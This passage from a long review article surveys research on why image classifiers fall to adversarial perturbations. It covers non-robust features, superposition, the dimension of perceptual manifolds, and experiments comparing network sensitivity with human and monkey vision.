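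A person would call every label in this set wrong. Yet when the wrong classes were chosen at random, a new network trained on the set classified 63.3 per cent of the original CIFAR-10 test images correctly, where guessing gives 10 per cent. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the figure was 87.9 per cent.

They also ran a harder version, in which the wrong class was always the next one in a fixed order. The visible object then predicts the label in training but misleads the network on the test, because a network that learns to answer "cat" for pictures of birds will misclassify the birds in the test images. The new networks were still right on 43.7 per cent of the CIFAR-10 test images and 64.4 per cent of those from ImageNet, so they must have learned a good deal from the tiny alterations.

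These results also suggest why attacks carry over between networks. If two networks learn the same non-robust features, an attack that reverses those features will fool both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with the fixed order. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by attacks made for the original network.

### A fault in the data that more data would not cure

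This is a third position, between the data explanation and the foundational one. The fault comes from the data, because the photographs really contain these patterns. But more photographs from the same source would contain them too, and would only add evidence that the patterns predict the class.

Ilyas and colleagues analysed the task of distinguishing two classes whose inputs are normally distributed. Suppose there are only two input values. The first averages $+1$ or $-1$, depending on the class, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second averages $+0.05$ or $-0.05$, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The most accurate classifier weights each value by the size of its average divided by its variance, which gives weights of 4 and 125. It is right 99.9 per cent of the time, but an attacker who can move the input by 0.1 reduces that to 24 per cent, almost entirely by changing the second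 value. A classifier that uses only the first value is right 97.7 per cent of the time without an attack and 96.4 per cent under the same attack.

In this example, ordinary training with unlimited data leads to the fragile classifier because it is the more accurate one. The classifier is fragile because of a mismatch between two measures of distance. A step of 0.1 is tiny to a person who judges both values on the same scale, but it is five standard deviations of the second value. The example doesn't require high-dimensional data, a shortage of samples or an error in training.

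The position fits the earlier finding that half a million extra images did not make ordinary training robust. Ilyas and colleagues point out that it is also compatible with the theorem that robustness needs more examples. A network that has to ignore the non-robust features gets less information from each image, so it needs more images.

A different kind of training data could still help if it made the non-robust features useless for predicting the class. The repainted photographs that reduced networks' reliance on texture did this for one visible pattern. Nobody knows how to do it for patterns that people can't see, except by using a network that already resists attacks.

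### Attacks that carry no useful feature

The second experiment may be flawed because an attack towards "cat" might add a faint trace that people would recognise as catlike, and the new network might learn from that. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such robust cues can explain at least 23.5 points of an 88 per cent accuracy when the wrong classes are random. The objection is weaker for the version with the fixed order, because the visible object is a much stronger robust cue than any faint trace, and it points to the wrong answer.

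Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that some adversarial examples contain nothing useful at all. He attacked one network, $f$, while requiring ten other networks, $f_i$, trained on the same task, to keep giving the right answer. For an image of class $y$ and a target class $t$, the attack minimises

$$L(f, x, t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x, y).$$

A pattern that really predicts class $t$ would also sway the ten other networks, so the second term steers the attack away from it, leaving a quirk of $f$. Nakkiran then tested how often the attacks fooled a freshly trained network, and repeated the experiment in which a new network learns from attacked images labelled with the next class. The last two columns show how often this new network classified unaltered test images correctly and how often it gave the next class instead.

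| Attack | Fools the target network | Fools a fresh network | New network gives correct class | New network gives next class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, maximum norm | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, maximum norm | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Ordinary, straight-line | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, straight-line | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

His attacks fooled the target network almost every time but hardly ever fooled another one. A new network trained on them learned nothing useful; it learned to give the visible objects the wrong labels.

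Nakkiran also built a task without any non-robust features. Each image is all black or all white, with a little noise in every pixel, and 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. With black at $-1$ and white at $+1$, a simple linear classifier can tell the two apart even when an attacker changes every pixel by 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet-18 on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9 per cent of the labels, including the wrong ones. A perturbation of 0.01 then changed its answer for almost every test image. The network had still been robust after a single pass through the data. Fitting the wrong labels made its output much steeper, as one would expect from the law of robustness.

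Ilyas and colleagues replied that they had never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. As long as some do, removing the quirks of individual networks will not end the problem. But Nakkiran's attack succeeded on 98.6 per cent of images without using features that other networks share, so an attacker might still fool networks trained on a dataset cleaned of every non-robust feature. The experiments do not show how much robust accuracy would improve if only one of the two causes disappeared.

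### Real patterns or artefacts

Both sides in this exchange assume that a pattern is either real or noise. The philosopher Cameron Buckner argued in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that it could also be an artefact, a systematic pattern that arises from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, although the horn's frequency stays the same. This is the Doppler effect, which misleads people who don't know about it but can be used to measure the train's speed.

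His closest comparison is with the Gibbs phenomenon. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower without removing it. The overshoot reliably shows where the jump is, so it is useful in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, but anyone who reads the signal's height from it will be wrong. Non-robust features may similarly predict the class because of how networks process images, and only under the conditions in which the network learned.

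Buckner doesn't claim that all non-robust features are artefacts. Some birds see four primary colours and can detect markings in plumage that people can't, and those markings are real. He proposes to separate artefacts from real patterns by analysing the same data with many different methods. A pattern that turns up under all of them is less likely to be an artefact.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment close to this test. They made robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, using ordinary and adversarially trained classifiers as Ilyas and colleagues had. They then trained networks on these datasets in four ways: with class labels, by matching altered copies of the same image, by filling in hidden patches, and by removing noise. For the last three, they then fitted a simple classifier to the network's features.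 They divided each network's accuracy by the same method's accuracy on natural images, so a value of 1 means that no accuracy was lost.

On Tiny ImageNet, the non-robust images scored 0.645 when the network learned from labels, but only 0.141 when it learned by removing noise. The robust images scored 0.880 and 0.861, respectively. On CIFAR-10, the lowest score across the four methods was 0.307 for non-robust images and 0.791 for robust ones. Attacks also carried over poorly between training methods, even when the network design was the same, but they carried over well between different designs that learned from labels.

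Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one training method. This conclusion depends on their criterion that a real feature must be usable by every method. A faint pattern that predicts labels is still useful for classification, even if it helps little with another method's task of filling in missing image patches. But the experiment does weaken the view that brittleness comes from the data alone, because the patterns a network learns from the same photographs depend heavily on what its training rewards.

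Li and colleagues also used AutoAttack to test the robust dataset. At the original budget of 0.5, a network trained on it with labels kept 18.9 per cent accuracy, close to the 21.9 per cent that Ilyas and colleagues measured. Under a maximum-norm budget of 4/255, half the usual one, the best accuracy they quote was about 12 per cent. When they trained with the other methods on robust images made with a maximum-norm robust classifier, accuracy fell as low as 0.23 per cent. Removing non-robust features from the images is therefore not enough to make a network robust, and they suggest working on the data and the models together.

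### Superposition

These experiments only test which patterns in the input affect a network's output. Research on superposition studies the network's internal representations to find out why many faint patterns can add up to a wrong answer.

Researchers who study the insides of networks often describe the activity $h$ of a layer as a sum of features, each with its own direction $f_i$ and a strength $a_i$:

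$$h = \sum_{i=1}^{k} a_i f_i + b.$$

A layer with $n$ units has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other. Networks seem to store many more features than that by using directions that are nearly at right angles, which is called superposition. An active feature $i$ then also produces a false signal of size $a_i \langle f_i, f_j\rangle$ in every feature $j$ whose direction overlaps with its own. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once, which is normally the case. The network can suppress small false signals with a threshold.

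An attacker can defeat the threshold by making many small false signals add up. Suppose the feature "whiskers" overlaps by 0.1 with each of 100 unrelated features, and the network ignores any signal below 0.3. One unrelated feature at full strength, 1, causes a false signal of 0.1, which has no effect. If the attacker raises all 100 by only 0.05, the false signals total 0.5, and the network detects whiskers that aren't there. When each feature has its own input, the total change is 0.5 in straight-line distance, half the change needed to switch on a single feature fully. This is the linear argument applied to a network's internal features instead of pixels.

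Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on small networks trained to compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They could measure superposition exactly, as the number of features stored per hidden unit. They could also control it, because a network stores more features when each one is active less often. They trained 30 networks in which each feature was active between 10 and 100 per cent of the time, and attacked them with perturbations a tenth as long as the average input.

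Networks with more superposition were more vulnerable, except for one dip in vulnerability where the network arranged its features in opposite pairs. Gorton and Lewis also found that training the networks on an equal mix of clean and attacked inputs made them store fewer features per unit. In the pair of networks they compared in detail, the robust one had about half the average interference of the other. The robust networks resisted attacks better than their level of superposition would predict, so the arrangement of the features seems to matter as well as their number.

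The evidence from real networks is less direct because no one can yet set the level of superposition in an image classifier. Gorton and Lewis therefore tested only whether robustness reduces it. They used ResNet-18 networks that other researchers had trained on ImageNet to resist attacks of different sizes. To these they fitted sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's activity from a few features out of a long list. With the same number of active features, the autoencoders rebuilt the activity of the more robust networks more accurately, which suggests that these networks had less superposition.

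Gorton and Lewis say they can't think of another change that would lower this error. But it might also fall because a robust network ignores many fine details of the image, so its activity contains less information to reconstruct, whether or not its features overlap less. They also acknowledge that the experiment can't show that superposition makes real networks vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) links gradient attacks to the same kind of interference, and also draws on both toy models and public datasets.

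If superposition is a main cause of brittleness, more varied data could make a network of fixed size more brittle, since the network would have more features to store in the same space. A larger network would have more room, but training might use it to store new features instead of separating existing ones.

### Everything a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked how large a part of image space a network assigns to one class. They define the perceptual manifold of a class $c$ as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to it with high confidence,

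$$\mathrm{PM} = \{x \in [0,1]^D : p(c \mid x) > p_0\},$$

where $D$ is the number of input values and $p_0$ is usually 0.9. To sample this set, they start from random static, with every value drawn evenly between 0 and 1. They repeatedly change the image in the direction that most raises $\ln p(c \mid x)$, clip the values to the allowed range, and stop once the probability passes $p_0$.

They estimate the dimension of the set from up to a million such samples, in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

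$$d_{\mathrm{PR}} = \frac{\big(\sum_j \lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. If they vary equally in all $D$ directions, it is $D$. The other measure uses only local distances. For each sample, let $\mu$ be the distance to its second-nearest neighbour divided by the distance to its nearest. On a set of dimension $d$, the share of samples with a ratio below $\mu$ is

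$$F(\mu) = 1 - \mu^{-d}.$$

The typical ratio shrinks as the dimension $d$ grows, from about 1.035 in 20 dimensions to 1.0014 in 500. The number of samples needed for a reliable estimate grows exponentially with $d$, so for networks this measure gives only a lower bound.

| Model and images | Participation ratio, model | Participation ratio, photographs | Neighbour estimate, model | Neighbour estimate, photographs |
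|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, CIFAR-10 (3,072 values) | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| CLIP, "a photo of a cat" (3,072 values) | 2,650 | 10 | at least 412 | 21 |
| CLIP, scenes such as bedrooms (150,528 values) | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

For an ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the set had more than 130,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, compared with about 20 for photographs. The samples for all these models look like static to people. CLIP's set was as large for a meaningless string of letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

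Salvatore and colleagues call the difference exponential misalignment, because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. They propose it as the origin of adversarial examples: a set that fills nearly all of image space must pass close to every image. To support this, they calculate the distance from a random point to a $d$-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a $D$-dimensional cube. The expected squared distance is about

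$$\frac{D-d}{6} + \max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{d}{6}} - R_{\mathrm{eff}}\Big\}^2,$$

where $R_{\mathrm{eff}}$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. Two random values between 0 and 1 differ by 1/6 on average when squared, so each of the $D-d$ directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent adds 1/6. In the remaining directions, only the part of the distance beyond the ellipsoid's surface counts. For 3,072 values, Salvatore and colleagues report a squared distance of about 500 for low-dimensional ellipsoids and about 50 for full-dimensional ones.

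Their hypothesis predicts that more robust networks have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds that lie farther from random points. Both predictions held among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, nearly all of them adversarially trained. The participation ratio fell from about 3,060 for the ordinary network to about 250 for the most robust ones, and the squared distance from random static rose from near zero to about 600. The trends also appeared among ImageNet networks.

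The samples changed too. A network with 43 per cent robust accuracy still produced static for every class, with participation ratios between 1,397 and 3,016. A network with 71 per cent robust accuracy produced some samples recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer, and the ratios for those classes were 140, 133 and 80. Even in the most robust networks, the main directions of variation matched those of photographs barely better than chance.

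### What the dimension measures

The paper concludes that networks can't become robust until their perceptual manifolds shrink to something like human dimensions. The measurements support this less well than the size of the gap suggests, partly because of where the sampling starts. Pure static varies equally in all directions, and a million samples of it give a participation ratio of

$$\frac{D}{1 + D/1{,}000{,}000},$$

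which is about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 130,800 for ImageNet. These are almost exactly the figures for the ordinary networks. An ordinary network becomes confident after a tiny change, so the samples are still essentially the static they started as. Had the search started from photographs, the same tiny changes would have left the ratio near that of photographs.

Salvatore and colleagues also repeated the search from photographs to measure distances, and found them only slightly shorter than from static. That is good evidence that an ordinary network's confident regions lie close to everything, including real images. But it also means that the trend in dimension is partly built into the method, because the more a network resists small changes, the farther the search has to move the static and the less the result resembles static. Robust accuracy and measured dimension would then be linked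 even if dimension had no causal effect.

The fixed threshold could strengthen the link. Robust networks typically give the right class a probability of only 60 to 70 per cent on test images they classify correctly, so a threshold of 90 per cent excludes many real photographs and forces the search to produce more extreme images. For CLIP, the threshold is an image-text similarity of 0.6, which excludes typical photographs of cats because they score about 0.3. Static scores about 0.25.

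The human side of the comparison has a different problem, which is that photographs are only some of the images people would accept. A picture of a cat with faint noise added in any direction still looks like a cat, so the human set extends at least slightly in all 3,072 directions. The same is true of any network whose output changes smoothly, however robust it is. Strictly speaking, people and networks therefore both have perceptual manifolds of full dimension, and the neighbour estimate would approach 3,072 for both with enough samples.

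Faint noise hardly affects the participation ratio, which depends on how much the images vary in each direction. Suppose the photographs have a ratio of 10 and their pixel values have a standard deviation of 0.25. Adding noise with a standard deviation of 8/255 raises the ratio only to 10.3, and even noise of 0.2 raises it only to 27. But people can recognize a cat in much stranger pictures than noisy photographs. For pictures in which the cat fills a quarter of the frame and the rest is random static, the ratio is about 230, close to the average for the most robust networks. There are vastly more such pictures than ordinary photographs, so a fair sample of everything people would call a cat might have a far higher dimension than 10 or 20.

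The ellipsoid formula also shows that dimension alone doesn't determine distance. A full-dimensional ball of radius 1 has a squared distance of about 468 from a random point, nearly as much as a low-dimensional ellipsoid. The short distances in the calculation come from ellipsoids that are also very wide, with radii between 6 and 30. Even then, a squared distance of 50 is a straight-line distance of 7.1, about four times the longest perturbation that a budget of 8/255 allows. The human set can be full-dimensional and still far from most points if it is thin in most directions.

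Finally, the trend across the 18 networks is a correlation, and adversarial training could cause both the lower dimension and the higher robust accuracy. A network that no longer responds to faint patterns will resist attacks and will also stop classifying static as cats. Salvatore and colleagues argue that non-robust features can't explain why the whole set shrinks, but a network that stopped responding to thousands of such features would show much the same change. To test whether dimension itself matters, researchers would have to reduce it without training on attacks and then measure robust accuracy. The paper describes this as a possibility for new training methods but reports no such experiment.

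## Comparisons with human and animal vision

Human vision is the usual counterexample to the claim that high-dimensional inputs make classifiers brittle. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) wrote in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that if the human brain resists some kind of adversarial example, this is an existence proof that a machine could resist it too.

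1. A photograph contains as many values when a person looks at it as when a network processes it, 150,528 at the usual size.
2. People classify photographs accurately, and no small perturbation changes their answers.
3. If high dimension alone made every accurate classifier fragile, it would make people fragile too.

High dimension alone therefore does not make every accurate classifier fragile. This conclusion concerns only geometry. Networks might still be brittle because their training data is too limited, or because of how developers build and train them.

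The premise that high dimension would make people brittle too is hard to dispute, since the theorems apply to any classifier, including a brain. The premise about the number of values is less secure. Elsayed and colleagues note that the eye has high resolution only in about the central five degrees of the visual field, so some of a photograph's fine detail never reaches the brain. Someone who blames dimension could therefore argue that people are robust because they discard dimensions, but then a network could do the same by blurring its input, and its brittleness would be fixable. Most of the research concerns the remaining premise, that human vision is robust.

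### Why human worst-case robustness is unknown

A gradient attack requires the weights of the system it targets, and nobody can compute gradients through a human brain. Researchers instead make perturbations with a network and show the results to people. This is a weak test, because people who resist an attack on a network might still be fooled by an attack on their own visual system. The same problem arises when testing networks. Nakkiran's attacks hardly ever fooled a freshly trained network, so anyone who tested that network with those attacks alone would have called it robust. The experiments on people can therefore show that they are at least somewhat sensitive, but not how robust they are in the worst case.

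If the true class of an image is whatever people see in it, people can never be wrong and are robust by definition. Elsayed and colleagues avoid this problem by using the label that people gave the unaltered photograph and assuming that the perturbation is too small to change the true class. This assumption is less likely to hold as perturbations grow, and it sometimes failed even at 8/255 in the human check on altered CIFAR-10 images.

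The experiments also measure perturbations in different ways. If every value in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels changes by $k/255$, the straight-line length of the perturbation is

$$\sqrt{150{,}528}\times\frac{k}{255} \approx 1.52\,k.$$

A budget of 8/255 therefore corresponds to a length of about 12. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart.

### Perturbations made with ordinary networks

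Elsayed and colleagues showed 38 people photographs from three pairs of classes, such as cats and dogs, for 63 or 71 milliseconds. Each photograph was followed by a rapid series of random patterns to interrupt further processing. The researchers designed perturbations to fool ten networks at once, changing pixel values by 32/255, a Euclidean length of about 49. They put a layer in front of the networks that blurred images roughly as the eye does. As a control, they added the same perturbations upside down. These flipped perturbations hardly affected the networks.

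People made more mistakes when the perturbations were the right way up. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), several of the same researchers report a matching experiment in which the error rate rose by an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points over the control. Elsayed and colleagues also forced some errors, for example by showing an aeroplane altered towards "dog" and offering only "cat" and "dog" as answers. People chose the target class more often than chance, so the perturbations did more than degrade the image. With unlimited time, people generally still recognised the original object.

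Veerabadran and colleagues then used much smaller perturbations and set no time limit. In one experiment, participants saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, one altered towards one class and the other towards another. For example, they chose which of two pictures of an omelette looked more like a cat. When the perturbation was 2/255, their choices followed it 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A network that had not been used to make the perturbations followed them 85.3 per cent of the time. The human bias was small but statistically reliable, and it grew with the size of the perturbation.

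These choices show that people are sensitive to the perturbations, not that they misclassify the images. Both versions showed the original object equally well, so it could not guide the answer. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to classify single images, the participants made relatively few errors, even at 16/255. So far, the premise that people are robust holds up well, but only against attacks made with ordinary networks.

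### Perturbations made with better models of the brain

Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, came closer to attacking a visual system directly. They recorded from 21 sites in a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the brain pathway that supports object recognition, and built a network model of these sites. Over six days, they repeatedly attacked the model, showed the monkey the resulting images and used its responses to improve the model. For the smallest perturbations, the effect on the real neurons grew by a factor of 2.7 between the second day and the sixth, so stopping early would have overstated the neurons' robustness.

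They defined the sensitivity of a site with response $r$ as

$$\tilde s(\epsilon) = \frac{1}{\sigma}\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2<\epsilon}\big|r(x)-r(x+\delta)\big|\Big],$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the site's responses to unaltered images. Dividing by $\sigma$ makes neurons comparable with the units of a network. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive than the units of an ordinary ResNet-50, but slightly more sensitive than those of adversarially trained networks. And the monkey's figure is a lower bound, because the attack relied on an imperfect model.

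Some of the effective perturbations had a length of only 1, less than the change from turning one pixel from black to white. People who compared images altered this much with the originals were right 51 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. At a length of 10, altered images from a site's least preferred category made it fire at an average of 310 spikes a second, compared with 216 for its most preferred category.

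None of this shows that the monkey saw anything different. Guo and colleagues suggest that primate recognition may be less robust than people assume, or that the brain corrects errors by combining many neurons. Their experiment can't be used to determine which explanation is right.

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested whether image perturbations generated by neural networks change what people see. They showed images to 119 people for 200 milliseconds and asked them to choose among nine categories, such as dog, bird and crab. With perturbations of length up to 30 from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, about 90 per cent of answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbations were designed to make people see a particular category, people chose it about 60 per cent of the time, against 11 per cent by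 chance. Perturbations of the same size from an ordinary ResNet-50 had almost no effect.

This is strong evidence that earlier experiments underestimated human sensitivity because they used the wrong networks. People still did better than the robust networks. Disrupting people to the same degree took a perturbation about twice as large.

It is less clear whether people were really fooled. A change of length 30 is equivalent to changing every pixel value by about 20/255, two and a half times the usual budget. Guo and colleagues had earlier reported other researchers' objection that budgets above about 20 make it trivial to change what people see, because an attacker can paste in a different object. Gaziv and colleagues found that random noise of length 30 does not disrupt recognition and that blending in a photograph of the target category does not work either. But neither control tests the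 objection, since a pasted object can be small and sharp. If nearly everyone sees a crab in an altered picture of a dog, one could equally say that it has become a picture of a crab.

Nobody has shown that people often misname clearly visible objects after perturbations within the size limits usually set for photographs, but nobody has been able to run the direct attack on human vision that would settle the question. Adversarially trained networks provide better evidence than people do that high dimension alone can't explain why ordinary networks fail so completely. They take just as many input values as ordinary networks, and they are far more robust even when researchers attack them directly. High dimension might still set some lower limit on errors.

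### The dispute over fooling images

Networks also give confident answers to patterns and static in which people see no object. One set of such images has been described as "totally unrecognizable to human eyes". Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, tested this by asking people to guess the network's label. Given that label and a random one, people picked the network's 74 per cent of the time. When participants chose from all 48 labels, about 90 per cent of them agreed with the network more often than expected by chance.

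Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found that agreement was rarer than this last figure suggests. Random guessing would produce an average of one match in 48 trials, so anyone with two or more matches was counted as agreeing with the network, as were half of those with exactly one. By this measure, about 45 per cent of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. On average, people matched the network on about 10 per cent of the images, compared with 2 per cent expected by chance, and none of the 335 participants matched it on as many as half.

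Dujmović and colleagues then ran their own experiments. One image that the network called a volcano contains a glowing orange curve. When the other options were things that might also contain such a curve, such as a lighter or a table lamp, people agreed with the network 28.5 per cent of the time across ten such images, barely above the 25 per cent expected by chance. With random alternatives, they agreed 49.8 per cent of the time, apparently because they used colour and outline to rule out unlikely labels. For a new set of images that looked like static, agreement was no better than chance.

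Firestone, who reviewed the paper by Dujmović and colleagues for the journal *eLife*, replied that he and Zhou had claimed only that the images are not totally unrecognisable, and that the reanalysis still supports this. He is right, since agreement did exceed chance. But the new experiments are good evidence against the stronger claim that people and networks recognise objects in these images in the same way. The dispute has little bearing on small perturbations of photographs, because the images in these experiments never showed an object.

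### Images that split robust networks

If adversarial training made networks see as people do, robust networks should also agree with people about unusual images. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this with images designed to make two robust ImageNet classifiers disagree. For each image, they assigned class $A$ to one network and class $B$ to the other, and searched the inputs of an image generator for a picture $x$ that minimised

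$$-\ln p_1(A\mid x) - \ln p_2(B\mid x).$$

Here $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the two networks assign. If both are 0.9, the sum is 0.21. If one is 0.99 and the other 0.01, the sum is 4.6, so the search cannot succeed by raising only one network's probability. The generator was trained on photographs, which kept the results looking like objects, though some were hard to describe.

Reznik and colleagues used four networks, which form six pairs, and eight classes, such as lion and race car. For each pair of networks and each assignment of two classes to the pair, they kept the three images on which the networks disagreed most confidently, 1,008 in all. Sixty people each judged 168 of these images, so each image received ten judgements. They chose between the two networks' labels, with no time limit.

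The table shows how often each network matched individual people's choices on images designed to make it disagree with another network. Robust accuracy was measured on ImageNet photographs with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Matches with people's choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 71.0% | 42.2% | 51.3% |
| ViT-B | 74.7% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.8% | 60.1% | 50.8% |
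| Swin-L | 79.7% | 62.3% | 49.3% |

A person's choice matched the majority judgement of the other participants 85.0 to 86.8 per cent of the time. The networks matched people's choices near 50 per cent of the time, even when all ten people agreed or when people said they were certain.

People chose between two answers, one from each of two networks, so every choice counted for one network and against the other, and the four networks' scores had to average 50 per cent. The informative result is that people sided with each network about equally often when two robust networks disagreed, and no network scored much higher than the rest. By contrast, when Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose preferences matched those of one network, that network scored 85.5 to 87.9 per cent, which would leave the other three averaging about 38 per cent.

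Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the images. On average, these networks matched an individual person's choice 67.3 per cent of the time, while two people who saw the same image agreed 81.3 per cent of the time. This comparison is fairer, but the images were still selected because robust networks disagreed about them. No images were selected because people disagreed about them, and doing so would probably have lowered the human figure. The 14-point difference is therefore weak evidence of how often networks and people disagree on ordinary photographs.

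The results don't contradict the networks' measured robustness, because the images were not small alterations of photographs. Adversarial training controls a network's answers only close to its training images. The experiment is good evidence that such training does not give the network human category boundaries for images further away.

### What people have seen and how their vision works

The remaining difference could come from experience. Veerabadran and colleagues point out that even millions of photographs are less rich than the surroundings in which people learn to see, and cite studies in which networks trained on more data resisted attacks better. Dujmović and colleagues also suggest that data closer to human experience might help. But although the 17 robust networks had all been trained to classify ImageNet photographs, two of them agreed on only 67.2 per cent of Reznik and colleagues'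 images, no more than a network agreed with a person. This is partly because the images were selected for disagreement, but the result also suggests that training images leave much undetermined about how a network classifies unusual ones.

The other possibility is that human vision works differently. Veerabadran and colleagues note that people use vision for many tasks besides naming things, perceive scenes as separate objects in three dimensions, and have a visual cortex with connections that run backwards and sideways as well as forwards. For each of these differences, they cite experiments in which a network with a similar property became more robust. Reznik and colleagues suggest training classifiers to model what the images of each class look like, because this might guide their answers on images far from any in the training data.

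Biological neurons respond differently each time they receive the same input, and this random variation may also help. *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception* (2021) found that adding such variation to networks made them less vulnerable to attacks in both vision and hearing, with a trade-off in performance on clean inputs. This favours an explanation based on mechanism, because the variation adds no training data.

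The evidence is mixed on whether backward and sideways connections in the brain protect people from perturbations. Elsayed and colleagues found that their perturbations affected people mainly when time was short, and suggested that these connections, which need time to act, might protect people who look for longer. Attacks made with purely forward networks may also not work on a brain that uses the other connections. Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations worked about equally well at viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so extra time gave little protection against them. But Gaziv and colleagues did not show disruptive patterns after their images, so the brain may have continued processing even the images shown for the shortest times after they disappeared.

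Some researchers claim that networks have become worse models of biological vision as they have grown larger and more accurate. Reznik and colleagues' results give this only slight support. Among the 17 networks, agreement with people was not significantly related to size, clean accuracy or robust accuracy, with correlations between $-0.31$ and 0.15. With so few networks, a correlation would need a magnitude of about 0.5 to be significant, so a moderate decline could have gone undetected. ResNet-101 was the smallest and least accurate of the original four networks, yet it agreed with people significantly more often than ViT-B and Swin-L did on images designed to make other networks disagree. Its training also differed from theirs, so size and accuracy may not be the reason.

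The answer also depends on the training method and on what researchers compare. When Guo and colleagues compared networks to find a base for their model of monkey neurons, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 did best on all three tests. A network can therefore become both more robust and more like the brain, even though more robust networks did not agree more closely with people on Reznik and colleagues' images.

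People don't learn to see by studying attacked images, so their robustness must have a source other than adversarial training, and Gaziv and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Comparing adults with networks can't identify that source, because adults differ from networks in both experience and biology. A more direct test would train a network in the ordinary way on human-like experience and then attack it. The training modelled on infant vision partly does this, but neither Lu and colleagues nor Cai and colleagues tested it against attacks of the usual size.
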